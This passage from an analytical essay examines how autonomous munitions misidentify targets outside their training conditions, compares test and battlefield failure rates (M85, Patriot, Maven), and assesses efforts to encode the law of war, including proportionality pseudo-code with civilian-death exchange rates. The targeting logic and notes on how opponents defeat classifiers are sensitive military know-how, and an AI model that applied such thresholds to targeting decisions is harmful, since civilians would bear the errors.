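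Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that neither method measures unfamiliarity. A classifier learns only the differences it needs for its task. An aeroplane may share the features that a classifier uses to tell dogs from cats, so the classifier may label it a dog with great confidence. In one experiment, they trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks and showed it dogs. The feature method scored 0.537 at telling the dogs from the familiar classes, where 0.5 is guessing, because the network's training had not required it to tell cats from dogs. Larger networks and training with examples of unfamiliar objects did not solve the underlying problem, although Li and colleagues accept that these methods sometimes do reasonably well on standard tests.

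Tests on radar images of ships had similarly mixed results. In *Cross-Dataset Transfer and Unknown-Class Detection in Imbalanced SAR Ship Classification*, Awais, Reggiannini and colleagues (2026) used two satellite collections showing cargo ships, tankers and fishing vessels. They left one type out of training and measured how well different warning scores picked it out later. When tankers were left out of the first collection, the best feature-based score reached 88 on a scale where 100 is perfect and 50 is guessing, but the best confidence-based score was below 43. When tankers were left out of the second, the best feature-based score was about 49. A third method, which repeats each prediction with parts of the network randomly switched off and measures how much the answers vary, stayed close to 50 throughout. An engineer who tested only the first collection could reasonably have chosen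 a method that failed on the second.

A gap in the training data can also make mistakes more likely in a way that is hard to notice. In one of Shaya's tests, a network trained only on shallow-angle images of 40 vehicle types recognised 22.4 per cent of them from a steep angle. After Shaya also trained it on steep-angle images of 30 of the types, its accuracy on steep-angle images of the other ten fell to 9 per cent, and it labelled almost 90 per cent of those images as one of the 30. It had apparently learned to treat the steep angle itself as a sign of those 30 types. It correctly recognised 69 per cent of the steep-angle images of the 30 types, so a user could easily have thought that it worked at that angle. Shaya describes the errors as confident misidentifications, but the published results show the network's labels, not its confidence in them.

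Warnings can also be too frequent. In *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025), four versions of a radar classifier flagged between 48 and 92 per cent of the same images as unfamiliar, although such classifiers usually recognised the vehicles in them correctly. If the munition relied on warnings like these, it might reject most of its real targets. *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2026) describes a related dispute over which changed images a model should learn to handle and which it should reject. Rejection is better when the image contains too little information to decide, as when smoke hides most of a vehicle.

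Suppose the munition passes 50 unfamiliar civilian vehicles and would mistake 15 of them for launchers. A warning system that flags 80 per cent of unfamiliar objects would leave three mistakes if it worked equally well on all 50. But the 15 are probably the vehicles whose features most resemble a launcher's, and a warning system based on the same features is likely to miss more than three of them.

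Designers can add checks for changed conditions that do not depend on the network's confidence. Shaya proposes calculating how far the current viewing angle is from the nearest training images of each vehicle type, and passing the decision to an analyst if the difference is large. The munition has no analyst, but it could fly on without attacking. Its instruments could also detect when temperature or visibility was outside the tested range. However, these checks cannot detect that a lorry is of a new kind.

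### Opponents who adapt

Snow may confuse a classifier by chance, but an enemy will look for its weaknesses and exploit them. An enemy who finds a decoy that fools the classifier can use it every day, and the average error rate from a test then poorly predicts how often the weapon will fail.

Warning systems offer less protection against deliberately altered images. *TASTE* (2026) describes confidence-based checks as known to struggle with these images, because they can stay close to the training data and still cause a serious error. Most experiments alter digital pictures, which is easier than changing how a vehicle looks to a moving sensor, so their success rates are probably higher than an enemy would achieve in the field. An army also benefits from secrecy at first, but may lose it once the enemy recovers an unexploded munition.

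Enemy adaptation can endanger civilians even if it only makes the munition miss its targets. After too many misses, a force will be tempted to lower the threshold for identifying a target or widen the target profile, and either change can lead the weapon to classify more civilian lorries as targets. Testers can prepare for this by having a separate team try to defeat the weapon, then measuring false alarms again after every correction.

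### The M85 in Lebanon

Laboratory results do not establish how weapons behave in war. The best-known comparisons between tests and use are old and concern older equipment. The clearest involves the M85, an Israeli bomblet with no recognition software that artillery shells scatter over an area. It is supposed to explode on landing and has a back-up mechanism to destroy itself if it does not.

The manufacturer of the M85 bomblet and the armies that bought it cited tests in which about 1 per cent failed to explode. Israel fired large numbers of them into southern Lebanon in 2006. Norwegian People's Aid, which clears mines and unexploded bombs, studied strike sites there with weapons specialists. Its 2007 report, *M85: An Analysis of Reliability*, put the failure rate at about 10 per cent. At that rate, a shell carrying 49 bomblets leaves about five unexploded on the ground, compared with about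 one for every two shells at the rate cited from tests.

The 10 per cent failure rate for the M85 is an estimate, because investigators had to infer how many bomblets had landed. Even so, counting errors alone are unlikely to explain a tenfold difference from the test results. Testers can choose their ground and handle the ammunition carefully, while bomblets in war also land in orchards and soft soil. The difference could be larger or smaller for a more complicated weapon, but the M85 shows that even a failure that is easy to count may be much more common in use than in tests.

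In 2008 more than 100 states adopted the Convention on Cluster Munitions, which bans most such weapons and makes no exception for low failure rates. The United States did not join. When it decided in July 2023 to send cluster shells to Ukraine, the Pentagon said, again relying on its own tests, that no more than 2.35 per cent of their bomblets would fail.

### Patriot in 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, the American air-defence system Patriot shot down two friendly aircraft, a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three airmen. In a third incident, an American F-16 fired on a Patriot radar that had targeted it. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed the system's performance and published a summary in January 2005.

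Patriot did well against the ballistic missiles it was designed to stop, with eight confirmed successes and one probable success in the nine engagements the board counted. The problem was identifying friendly aircraft. The designers had expected heavy missile attacks and made the system largely automatic, and the army trained crews to trust it. The war brought few missiles and about 41,000 friendly flights, so with some 60 Patriot units in the field, even a very rare error was likely to happen.

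A British inquiry found that the system had classified the Tornado as an anti-radar missile, and that the system's crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. The classification rules were too broad, and the aircraft's identification signal had probably failed. People were therefore involved in the decision, but they had little time or information to question the system's classification.

This was only partly a failure to foresee new conditions because, according to the board, training exercises had already revealed the poor identification of friendly aircraft and nobody had fixed it. The board recommended better identification and more control for operators. Similar mistakes still happen with other systems. In December 2024 the American cruiser Gettysburg shot down an F/A-18 from its own carrier group over the Red Sea, though in that case the crew decided to fire. Both aviators survived.

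### Two American recognition systems

In 2021 Major General Daniel Simpson of the US Air Force described an experimental target recogniser that had seemed to work well. Its training data showed a single missile from an oblique angle. When the Air Force used it to find several missiles from almost directly above, it was right about 25 per cent of the time but reported around 90 per cent confidence, according to Defense One.

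No technical report accompanied his account, so outsiders cannot check the number of images or how the developers calculated confidence. The system was also only a prototype. But his explanation closely fits Shaya's angle experiments. A commander who trusted the reported confidence would have expected one error in ten, but the system was wrong about three times in four.

Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 to analyse drone video, has been in real use for years. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that soldiers of the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps correctly identified tanks 84 per cent of the time, and Maven's software about 60 per cent. The software's figure fell below 30 per cent in snow, and it also had difficulty with desert terrain. These figures came from military users, not a published trial, and a fair comparison would also require the soldiers' results in snow. They do suggest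 that years of investment and operational data had not stopped performance from dropping in difficult conditions by then. Maven's developers may have improved it since, but showing this would require new results from similar conditions.

### Terminal guidance in Ukraine

In Ukraine, jamming often cuts the link between a drone and its pilot shortly before impact. Manufacturers have therefore added terminal guidance, software that tracks a target the pilot has selected and steers the drone for the last part of the flight. Because a person still picks the target, most of these drones are not autonomous weapons in the sense used here.

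Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, reported in 2025 that autonomous navigation raised the share of drones reaching their targets from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent. Her figures draw on the experience of developers and soldiers, not an independent trial. A large improvement is plausible when jamming causes most of the failures. But the figures measure whether the drone hits what the pilot selected, so they would be just as high if the pilot had selected the wrong vehicle. Following an object also depends on the conditions, as when the detector lost a visible drone after the contrast changed.

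In 2023 the Ukrainian company Saker told New Scientist that its drones had carried out a small number of attacks without a person selecting the target. Saker did not publish an error rate, and no independent investigator has established how many of the targets were lawful. The war in Ukraine has produced strong evidence that guidance software helps against jamming, but hardly any public evidence about false alarms.

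### Targeting in the 2026 Iran war

The United States began air strikes on Iran on 28 February 2026. According to an opinion article in EurAsian Times that draws on reports by American newspapers, US forces struck 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, partly thanks to AI. They used Anthropic's Claude with the Maven system to help find and prioritise targets. People made the decisions, so this was not an autonomous weapon. The number of targets is evidence of speed but doesn't measure accuracy.

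One of the strikes hit an elementary school and killed more than 150 children. On 11 March the New York Times reported that a preliminary Pentagon investigation had found the United States at fault, and that outdated targeting data may have been the cause. When the article appeared, nobody had established whether AI played any part in selecting the school.

The case therefore cannot count as evidence that an AI system failed. If outdated data was the cause, the case does show a danger that image recognition tests would not detect. Software can match a building perfectly to a database entry that describes how people used the building years ago. To judge whether AI contributed, investigators would have to establish where the coordinates came from, who checked them and how much time that person had.

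### Missiles, warships and radars

Most of this evidence concerns vehicles on land, and defenders of autonomous weapons can reasonably object that the weapons in service mainly attack other targets, such as incoming missiles. A missile attacking a ship is fast, flies straight at it and looks much the same to radar in any season. The open sea has no buildings, and a ship's defences use the same sensor from year to year. Scharre stressed that autonomous systems can fail badly outside the conditions they were programmed for, but in 2016 he still thought that forces could probably already use some of these weapons lawfully. He meant limited attacks on military vehicles in places without civilians, such as under the sea.

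Some of these systems have served for decades. The American Phalanx gun has protected ships since 1980 and can detect, track and fire at missiles automatically. Patriot also supports the argument, since in 2003 it did well against ballistic missiles, the narrow task its designers had in mind.

A long service record is weaker evidence than its length suggests, because ships spent most of those decades keeping watch without firing, and there were comparatively few real engagements. The record also includes accidents, such as one in 1991 when a Phalanx on the American frigate Jarrett fired at chaff, a cloud of metal strips that another ship had released to confuse an Iraqi missile, and hit the battleship Missouri. The Gettysburg's mistake also happened at sea, and both errors arose from having friendly forces nearby, not from civilians or complicated terrain.

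Recognising ships is harder than recognising missiles. When Awais and colleagues trained networks on one satellite's images of ships and tested them on another's, one network got 64.5 per cent right overall, but only by calling nearly every ship a cargo ship. It recognised no tankers or fishing vessels, even though the sea provided an empty background. The result is better evidence about changing sensors than about the sea, because one satellite recorded details of about 1.5 metres and the other of about 20. The networks also had to tell types of civilian ship apart, and telling warships from civilian ships may be easier.

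A weapon can recognise a radar by the signals it transmits. Weather affects these signals much less than it affects an image, but the weapon may still mistake a civilian transmitter for a radar target, or miss a radar whose crew has changed or switched off its signals.

The counter-argument is therefore strongest for missile defence on the open sea, where the sensor is unchanged and the supervising crew know where friendly aircraft are. A munition that searched only for the signals of one military radar, far from any civilian transmitter, could have some of the same advantages. For a munition that has to recognise launchers by their shape from above, over snow or between houses, the results from Maven and the radar experiments are much more relevant than decades of experience with ships shooting at missiles.

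## Whether the law of war can be written as program logic

If the munition's classifier worked as well over snow and between houses as it did on its test data, it could tell launchers from lorries. But whether an attack is lawful also depends on who is nearby and whether the harm to them would be excessive. Several teams have tried to write these questions into software. In this section, a program is reliable if it always does what its specification requires. A reliable program can still cause unlawful attacks if its specification doesn't match the law.

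### Three kinds of legal content

Some legal rules are fixed, such as "no attack outside this zone" or "no attack after 16:00". A program can apply these easily and without interpretation by comparing the munition's position and clock with stored values, though the comparison can still go wrong if the enemy jams satellite navigation.

Other parts of the law are factual conditions, such as whether a vehicle is a launcher or whether its crew has abandoned it. These questions have correct answers, but program logic cannot find them. It has to use a classifier and compare its score with a threshold, so any error the classifier makes carries over into the legal result.

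Evaluative standards such as "excessive" and "feasible" are different again, because two careful people who agree on every fact can still disagree about whether the standard is met. A program cannot apply such a standard until somebody turns it into numbers. Most duties combine several kinds of content. Most of the fixed rules in the table are ones that a force could add for itself.

| Duty | Fixed rule | Factual condition | Evaluative standard |
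|---|---|---|---|
| Distinction | Attack only listed types of vehicle | Is this one of them? | Would destroying it bring a "definite" advantage? |
| Doubt about a person | If in doubt, treat as a civilian | What is the person doing? | How much doubt is enough? |
| Proportionality | No strike within 200 metres of a building | Who is nearby? | Would the harm be "excessive"? |
| Precautions | Always keep a working link | Is another weapon available? | Would using it be "feasible"? |

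Code works well where the law is mostly fixed rules and arithmetic. *Programming Languages and Law* (2022) describes M++, a programming language for the French tax code. It follows the law's structure clause by clause, and engineers can use mathematical proofs to check that the calculations are correct. Someone still has to establish a taxpayer's income, but the tax then follows from the rules. The law of war has no comparable formula for its most important decision.

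### Proportionality in a few lines of code

ICRAC's *The Principle of Humanity in Conflict* calls proportionality a formidable challenge for machines that would have to make the judgement themselves. The rule looks simple enough as pseudo-code, meaning a program outline in ordinary words:

```
Before launch, people set:
    zone, end_time, threshold, value, rate

For each object the munition finds:
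    if it is outside zone, or the time is past end_time:
        do not strike
    else if the classifier's score is below threshold:
        do not strike
    else:
        harm = expected civilian deaths from a strike here and now
        advantage = value × chance of destroying the object
        if harm > rate × advantage:
            do not strike
        else:
            strike
```

The check on zone and time is a fixed rule, the check on the score is a factual condition, and the comparison of harm with advantage substitutes for the word "excessive". Suppose the commander values a launcher at 6 on a scale from 0 to 10, the program allows one expected civilian death per point, and a hit is certain to destroy the launcher. The munition will strike if the expected number of civilian deaths is six or fewer.

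To calculate the harm, the program has to estimate how many people are within reach of the blast and what share of them would die. If 40 people are at home above the launcher at night and three quarters of them would die, the expected harm is 30 deaths and the munition flies on. If eight are at home at midday, the expected harm is six deaths and the munition strikes. But if refugees have moved in with relatives and 16 people are at home at midday, the munition will still use the old figure of eight and strike, and about 12 people will die. The treaty rule also covers injuries and damage to civilian objects, so somebody has to decide how many broken legs or destroyed clinics count as much as one death, or the program will ignore injuries and damage.

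The value of a launcher is harder still to set, because it depends on the rest of the operation. A launcher that threatens tonight's air raid may be worth 6, but it may be worth only 1 if headquarters calls off the raid. Without a working link to headquarters, the program keeps using 6. The value can also depend on other strikes. If five launchers guard a valley and aircraft cannot enter until all five are gone, it is unclear how much of the advantage to credit to destroying the first one.

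The law provides no exchange rate between civilian deaths and military advantage. A committee that advised the Yugoslavia tribunal's prosecutor on NATO's 1999 bombing thought that a human rights lawyer and an experienced commander were unlikely to give the same relative weight to military advantage and civilian injury. A defender of coding can reply that any commander who decides consistently acts as if there were a rate, and that writing it down at least lets others examine it. That is a good reason to record how commanders decide, but it does not show that a single rate is correct. At one death per point, a target worth a hundred launchers would justify 600 deaths, which many people who accepted six for one launcher would refuse. Programmers could replace the constant rate with a curve, but somebody would then have to supply more numbers.

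These inputs also come from different people at different times.

| Input | Who supplies it | When | How it can be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected harm | Sensors and stored population figures | At the strike | People whom nobody saw or counted |
| Value of the target | The commander | Before launch | The operation has changed |
| Exchange rate | Headquarters, lawyers or the manufacturer | Possibly years earlier | Somebody chose it for another kind of operation |

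When a commander launches the munition without knowing the rate, an engineer or official, not the commander, has judged proportionality, and did so without knowing about the attack. Displaying the rate on the launch screen would help if the commander had the authority and time to change it.

The outline also leaves out precautions. If the launcher under the apartment block drove away in ten minutes, waiting would save the residents, but the launcher might fire at an aircraft before then. To choose between striking and waiting, the program would need the probability of each event and a number for how long it can feasibly wait.

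Programmers can avoid part of this problem because the law of war forbids some attacks but rarely, if ever, obliges a commander to make one. They don't have to find the exact point at which harm becomes excessive. They can set a limit so low that any reasonable commander would accept it, such as no strike if the program expects any civilian deaths. The 200-metre rule around buildings works in the same way. The program doesn't have to apply the evaluative standard because a person has already applied it, with a wide margin, but how well the limit protects civilians still depends on how accurately harm is estimated.

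### One speed limit, 52 programs

Even fixed rules leave programmers more to decide than they seem to. In 2013 Lisa Shay and colleagues asked 52 programmers to write software that would enforce a speed limit. Each worked alone and received the same sensor readings of a car's speed during an hour-long commute, along with the speed limits on the route. According to Practical Ethics' *Strict-ish liability?*, the results ranged from no tickets to one for every reading above the limit.

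Ars Technica's *Four academics conduct an "experiment in the law as algorithm"* (2013) reports that the programmers were computer science students at West Point, the US military academy, and had two weeks for the work. One group had to implement "the letter of the law". Another received a written specification that a computer scientist and a lawyer had checked, which reduced the differences but did not remove them. Under a literal reading of the law, one commuter could get more than 500 tickets in an hour, on a route that usually had between zero and two police cars.

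The disagreement was about how to apply the speed limit, not how fast the car was going. The programmers had to decide whether ten consecutive readings above the limit were one offence or ten, and whether to allow a margin, as police officers usually do. The car went over the limit on hills even when its cruise control was set exactly to the limit. Lawmakers had never settled these questions because an officer at the roadside could deal with them.

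The munition's programmers face similar choices. "Within 200 metres of a building" could mean 200 metres from its centre or from its nearest wall, and for a long warehouse the difference might be 50 metres or more. "Scores above 0.9" is also ambiguous. If the classifier examines a lorry 30 times a second for ten seconds, the munition could strike after one high score or only after a steady run of them. If each image had a 0.1 per cent chance of a false high score and the errors were independent, the chance of at least one in 300 images would be 26 per cent. Successive images of the same lorry are very similar, so the real figure would be lower, but the choice between one high score and a steady run could still change the false-alarm rate a great deal.

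The students worked without lawyers, but a weapons programme would employ them. *Code-ifying the Law* (Escher, Bilik and colleagues, 2024) tested whether legal expertise helps. Fifteen teams each turned part of the US bankruptcy code into an online tool meant to tell people how the law applied to them. Nine teams consisted only of computer scientists, and six paired a computer scientist with a law student. Even the teams with a law student mostly produced tools that gave incorrect advice and made the law seem stricter than it is. The participants did not notice the errors in their own tools.

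The teams were small and made up of students, so experienced professionals might do better. But the extract mixed clear and vague provisions, as the law of war does, and the researchers recorded more than 100 hours of work to trace the errors. They concluded that lawyers and programmers reason differently and had no good way to reconcile the two approaches. An error that makes a weapon's code stricter than the law lets some targets escape, but one that makes it looser gets people killed whom the law protects.

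### Hart's open texture

In *The Concept of Law* (1961), the British legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart gave the classic explanation of why rules leave some cases unsettled. He argued that general words have a settled core of meaning and an uncertain edge, a feature he called open texture. For example, a rule that bans vehicles from a park plainly covers a car, but it is unclear whether it covers a bicycle, roller skates or a child's electric toy car.

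He gave two reasons for it. Lawmakers cannot foresee every combination of facts, and they have not decided what they want in cases they never imagined. When the toy car arrives, somebody has to choose between quiet in the park and the child's enjoyment. More careful drafting can settle this case but not all the later ones.

Open texture affects factual words like "launcher" as well as words like "excessive". A farmer may be towing a burnt-out launcher away for scrap, or an army may have bolted missiles onto a fire engine. The classifier will give each a score, and whether it counts as a launcher will depend on whether that score passes the threshold, without any person having considered the case.

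The American legal scholar Lon Fuller thought Hart had not gone far enough. In 1958 he asked whether the ban on vehicles would stop veterans from putting a working military truck on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial. The truck is a vehicle by any definition, but the rule was hardly meant to cover it. The old launcher outside the museum is almost the same case. It matches the target profile perfectly, so only someone who understands why launchers are targets can tell that it is not one.

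Hart treated standards such as reasonable care separately. Lawmakers choose them when cases vary too much for a detailed rule, and leave the weighing to the people who will know the facts. "Excessive" is such a standard. Anyone who programs a fixed exchange rate between civilian harm and military advantage makes a decision in advance that the treaty left to those who plan or decide upon the attack.

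Hart still thought rules were useful, because most cases were plain. He thought law could be entirely mechanical only if people knew every possible combination of facts in advance. The open sea around a warship under missile attack comes much closer to that condition than a town does. Open texture is therefore a reason to use coded rules where surprises are rare, and it does not show that no part of the law can be coded.

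### Arkin's ethical governor

In 2009 Arkin and two colleagues described a prototype called the ethical governor, named after the device that keeps a steam engine within a safe speed. The ethical governor sits between the software that proposes an attack and the parts of the robot that carry it out, and it can block an attack or change how the robot makes it.

The governor turns sensor data and mission details into statements that are true or false, such as "target is inside the kill zone" or "target is near a cultural landmark". It then compares them with a list of prohibitions. Some come from the law of war and stay the same from mission to mission unless two people authorise a change. Others come from the rules of engagement for that mission. If any prohibition applies, the governor blocks the attack and reports which one.

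The governor permits the robot to fire only if no rule prohibits the attack and an instruction requires it, such as "enemy convoys must be engaged". Finally, it searches the available weapons and release positions for a combination that will destroy the target with the least harm to civilians and buildings. It compares the predicted damage with a table based on military necessity, which a person has rated from 1 to 5.

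| Military necessity | Highest collateral damage permitted |
|---|---|
| 1 | None |
| 2 | Low |
| 3 | Medium |
| 4 | Medium |
| 5 | High |

This table expresses the same exchange rate as the pseudo-code. Arkin and his colleagues described its values as purely hypothetical. If the governor controlled the loitering munition and treated 30 deaths in the apartment block as high damage, the table would forbid the attack at necessity 4 but permit it at necessity 5. "High" has no upper limit, so the table would also permit 300 deaths at necessity 5.

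The team tested the governor on a simulated drone and described two scenarios in detail. In one, the drone found enemy soldiers at a funeral, and the governor blocked the attack because the cemetery counted as a cultural landmark. In the other, an enemy convoy stood between a hospital, a crowded apartment building and a taxi. The governor found a release position for a 500-pound bomb that would spare both buildings, and it permitted the strike even though people in the taxi might die.

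Both results show that the logic did what its designers intended when the inputs were correct. The team acknowledged that accurate target recognition was a major assumption. The demonstration did not show that the rules matched the law. The law protects cultural property from attack, but it does not generally forbid attacking soldiers near it. The governor's rule was stricter than the law on this point, which is a safer error than being too permissive.

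Arkin told the science writer Paul Hyman that he did not know whether the Pentagon would use the design. He said that researchers hand in a finished project and get "little or no feedback".

### The model of Zurek, Kwik and van Engers

*Model of a military autonomous device following International Humanitarian Law* (Zurek, Kwik and van Engers, 2023) starts from the procedure that NATO commanders use to choose targets. Unlike Arkin's governor, the model combines explicit rules with machine learning. The same researchers had also presented this structure in *Designing International Humanitarian Law into military autonomous devices*.

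The system first lists its options, each a combination of target, weapon and method of delivery. It removes those aimed directly at protected people or objects. For each remaining option, it predicts the possible results and their probabilities, and scores every result for military advantage and civilian welfare. It then adds up each type of score, weighted by probability, to get the option's expected military advantage and expected level of civilian welfare.

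Every option has to pass five tests:

- No other option offers the same advantage with less civilian harm.
- The harm is not excessive compared with the advantage.
- The option has the best available ratio of advantage to harm.
- It meets the commander's goals for the mission.
- It uses no weapon that a treaty forbids.

If no option passes every test, the system does not attack. If several pass, it ranks them by military advantage. A commander can also delegate one test and keep the others, for example by choosing the target personally and letting a drone find the least harmful angle of attack.

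The paper's test uses a coefficient to mark where harm becomes excessive, but the paper gives no value for it. The scores for advantage and welfare are no easier to obtain. Engineers could write a formula for them, or ask people to score many imagined results and train software to predict those scores. Zurek and colleagues call this evaluation the key technical and moral challenge. They observe that all commanders would prefer five civilian deaths to ten, but that reasonable commanders may disagree about whether destroying a museum with its art is worse than destroying a hotel with guests inside.

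Smaller coding choices also affect the law that the system applies. Because the system uses expected values, it treats a small chance of many deaths like a certainty of a few. The tests can also run in parallel. If an engineer implements the formulas literally, an option that uses a banned weapon might eliminate every other option because it has the best ratio of advantage to harm, and also fail the weapons test. The system would then find no lawful attack even if one existed. Running the weapons test first would prevent this.

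The model is a framework, not a working weapon. It assumes that software can list the options and recognise unlawful targets, although its designers admit that recognising civilians who take a direct part in hostilities will be difficult. They report having tried some of the legal tests experimentally in other work. The model's main contribution is to separate the steps, which shows where a human value judgement enters.

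### Smaller ambitions

The Australian defence scientist Jason Scholz and his colleagues proposed a much more limited role for the software, which they call minimally just AI. It only blocks attacks on things that are clearly protected, such as a person with raised hands or an ambulance with a red cross. People still decide what to attack, but the software can stop the weapon if it recognises one of these signs on its way to the target.

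This design turns the law into a short list of factual conditions, each with a fixed rule, so it needs no exchange rate. If the software fails to recognise a sign, the attack goes ahead as it would have without the software. The design could therefore improve a guided missile as well as an autonomous weapon. Scholz and his colleagues argued for the idea but offered no results from combat. To show that it works, testers would have to measure how often the software misses a red cross in smoke, at night or from a steep angle.

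An enemy might also paint red crosses on launchers. The law forbids this, but it could become tempting if weapons automatically turned away from the symbol. A bigger limitation is that most civilians carry no such sign. This software cannot distinguish a building where a family lives above the launcher from an empty one, so it cannot replace a judgement about proportionality.

*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) focuses more on who is responsible for the rules. It describes an architecture called AULA, in which every AI system has an entry in a legal register that ties it to an identified person or organisation. Digital legal documents set out what the system may do, and software checks its actions against them as it operates. Some clauses are deterministic, so the same facts always give the same answer. Others require semantic evaluation, in which the answer depends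 on what the words mean in the situation.

Deterministic clauses suit a search zone or a time limit, but a clause containing the word "excessive" would need semantic evaluation, which brings back the original problem. AULA would at least make it easier to establish who set the munition's exchange rate and when. Blycha and colleagues include autonomous weapons among the AI systems they discuss, and their section on defence covers the chain of command and treats a mission plan as one of these digital legal documents. They list empirical validation and a formal specification among their open questions, so nobody has yet shown that AULA can keep even an office agent within the law.

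### Numbers in American targeting

Armed forces already use numbers to prepare decisions about proportionality. The American method, called collateral damage estimation, has five levels. Planners confirm that the target is valid and check for civilian buildings near it. If any are too close to the blast, they try a smaller warhead, a different fuse or another angle of approach. If buildings remain at risk, planners at the highest level estimate casualties from the area affected and from tables of how many people usually occupy that type of building by day and by night.

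The estimate corresponds to the line for harm in the pseudo-code, so that part of the rule can be calculated. Zurek and colleagues note that where planners have time, such technology has predicted incidental harm quite accurately. But the American method does not count passing cars, pedestrians whose presence nobody could predict, or secondary explosions, such as a launcher's own missiles blowing up. These omissions are serious for a munition that chooses where to strike during flight. Human planners can also watch a building for days and correct the table's figure.

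American commanders have also worked with casualty thresholds. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, an air strike expected to kill more than 30 civilians needed the approval of Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld. In July 2003, the New York Times reported that commanders had proposed more than 50 such strikes and that all were approved. The threshold determined who made the decision, not whether the strike was lawful. Killing 29 civilians to destroy one lorry would be excessive, even though the strike would not have needed Rumsfeld's approval.

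Engineers who copied this threshold into the munition as "do not strike if harm is above 30" would change its meaning. In 2003 an officer still had to judge whether harm below the threshold was excessive. If the munition applied the rule, nobody would make that judgement at that point, and the number would become a general permission to kill up to 30 people. The Israeli officers reported an allowance of 15 or 20 civilians for each junior militant, which raises the same concern because a preset number can easily replace the judgement it was meant to support.

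A better use of the threshold would keep its original purpose. If the munition's software estimated more than a very small number of deaths, it could send the case to an operator over the link, or the munition could fly on if the link was down.

### Models that learn without written rules

Machine learning seems to remove the need to define "excessive", just as it seemed to answer the claim that nobody can codify moral judgement. Engineers could collect thousands of past or imagined attacks, ask military lawyers which were proportionate, and train a model to give the same answers.

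The model would also have an advantage over the pseudo-code, which covers only the factors its programmers thought of. A model trained on varied examples may respond sensibly to something nobody listed, such as a wedding procession or a crew waving white sheets. This eases the problem of open texture, although the experiments with new terrain and new viewing angles are a reason not to expect too much.

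But a model trained on lawyers' judgements would still have an exchange rate. Testers could find it by keeping the rest of a case fixed and raising the number of expected deaths until the model's answer changed. Suppose one lawyer would accept at most four deaths for a launcher and another at most twelve. A model trained to predict the average of their limits would accept up to eight, which neither lawyer chose and the first considers unlawful. The engineers would have set this rate through their choice of lawyers and cases, without writing it down.

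Training data is scarce too. Courts have ruled on few difficult cases of proportionality, and the judges in the Galić case gave no formula even for an easy one. Military records contain many more decisions, but they show what commanders approved, which is not always what the law allowed. Rumsfeld approved every strike that needed his approval, so a model trained on those decisions would have no examples of refusals.

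The choice between rules and learning also affects what investigators can find out after an unlawful strike. For this reason, Zurek and colleagues want explicit legal tests, with less transparent methods used only to supply the inputs. They concede that human commanders could not explain exactly how much weight they gave to each additional death either. But investigators can question a commander and compare the answers with those of other officers. Reasonable commanders will also sometimes decide differently, while every copy of a learned model will give each additional death the same hidden weight until somebody retrains it.

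A language model could instead read the treaty's text and give reasons for its answer. It would not need a special set of labelled attacks, but its training and instructions would still influence how it weighs civilian lives against military advantage. It would also need the same facts, which legal reasoning cannot supply. For example, a munition without a communications link cannot find out that headquarters has called off the raid.

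### Whether the law becomes more mechanical

In *The Law of Targeting's Mechanization and Objectivization*, Vestner (2025) argues that the law is changing to fit the software. He examines the less definite parts of distinction, proportionality and precautions alongside current military technology, and concludes that using AI will make some of them more objective.

Parts of this are plausible. Feasibility depends on the information and means available, so a force that owns good software for estimating civilian harm may have to use it. A reasonably well-informed person would look at its estimate, and a commander who ignored a forecast of thirty deaths would find it hard to claim to be surprised by them. Courts might gradually come to expect such a forecast in every case, much as they would ask today whether a sniper had good optics, and this would make the factual side of the duties more uniform.

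The argument is weaker for the comparison itself. Better software can change an estimate from "many" to 30, but it cannot establish whether 30 is too many for one launcher. If armies start to use fixed rates, their practice will become more mechanical, but the law may not. Under the general rules on treaties, later practice counts towards a treaty's meaning when it shows that the parties agree on an interpretation. Armies usually keep their thresholds secret, which makes those thresholds poor evidence of agreement.

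Vestner describes a process that is still under way, so evidence from a few years of military AI cannot refute him. But the states that adopted the Geneva report in September 2026 affirmed that compliance with the law requires human control and judgement, which is hard to reconcile with letting a stored number determine what counts as "excessive". A more mechanical law would also give armies an incentive to raise that number. If an army could prove a strike lawful by showing that its software had approved it, raising the number would be the easiest way to make more strikes lawful.

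## Whether legal judgement can be scored

If an army wants to rely on software's approval of a strike, someone has to show that the software judges well. The obvious method is to describe a few hundred attacks, ask the software which are lawful, and count the right answers. Testers can find out whether a vehicle is a launcher by inspecting it, but to find out whether thirty deaths would be excessive, they can only ask what a reasonable commander would decide. In practice, this means asking real officers and lawyers and treating their answers as correct.

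Precautions are a mixed case, because they combine facts that testers can check with a judgement about what was feasible.

A test scored against expert opinion works only if the experts mostly agree. People who study expert judgement treat agreement as a large part of what "reliable" means, because a judgement is unreliable if it depends on which competent person makes it.

### Asking the experts

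In *Unreliable Protection*, De Wijze, Statman and colleagues (2020) tested whether people who know the proportionality rule apply it the same way. According to the Israel Democracy Institute's *Study Reveals*, they surveyed 289 academics in law and moral philosophy from 11 countries, 234 American and Israeli officers, and 960 members of the American public. Everyone read two military scenarios and answered questions about how much civilian harm would be legitimate in each.

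The team checked whether the experts' answers converged, changed with the facts that ought to matter, and resisted bias. Unlike the lay people, academics and officers responded well to the relevant facts and understood the rule in the abstract. But neither group came reasonably close to agreeing on the answer. Israeli officers tolerated fewer civilian deaths than American officers, and among both academics and officers, the level of agreement differed between Americans and non-Americans. De Wijze and colleagues concluded that the rule may not reliably protect civilians even when armies are trying to follow it.

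Raanan Sulitzeanu-Kenan, one of the researchers, described the missing number as a coefficient that turns military value into a permitted number of deaths. This is the same exchange rate that the pseudo-code needed. He told the Israel Democracy Institute that the team had hoped experts would help find it, "but they couldn't".

However, disagreement about a limit can exaggerate disagreement about actual attacks. Suppose ten officers would accept at most 0, 2, 3, 5, 6, 8, 10, 15, 20 and 40 civilian deaths in a strike on a launcher. Nine of them would approve a strike expected to kill one civilian, and all ten would refuse one expected to kill fifty. They would split evenly only on a strike expected to kill seven or eight. How much the disagreement matters therefore depends on how many real attacks fall between these extremes, which two scenarios cannot establish.

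### Facts and politics

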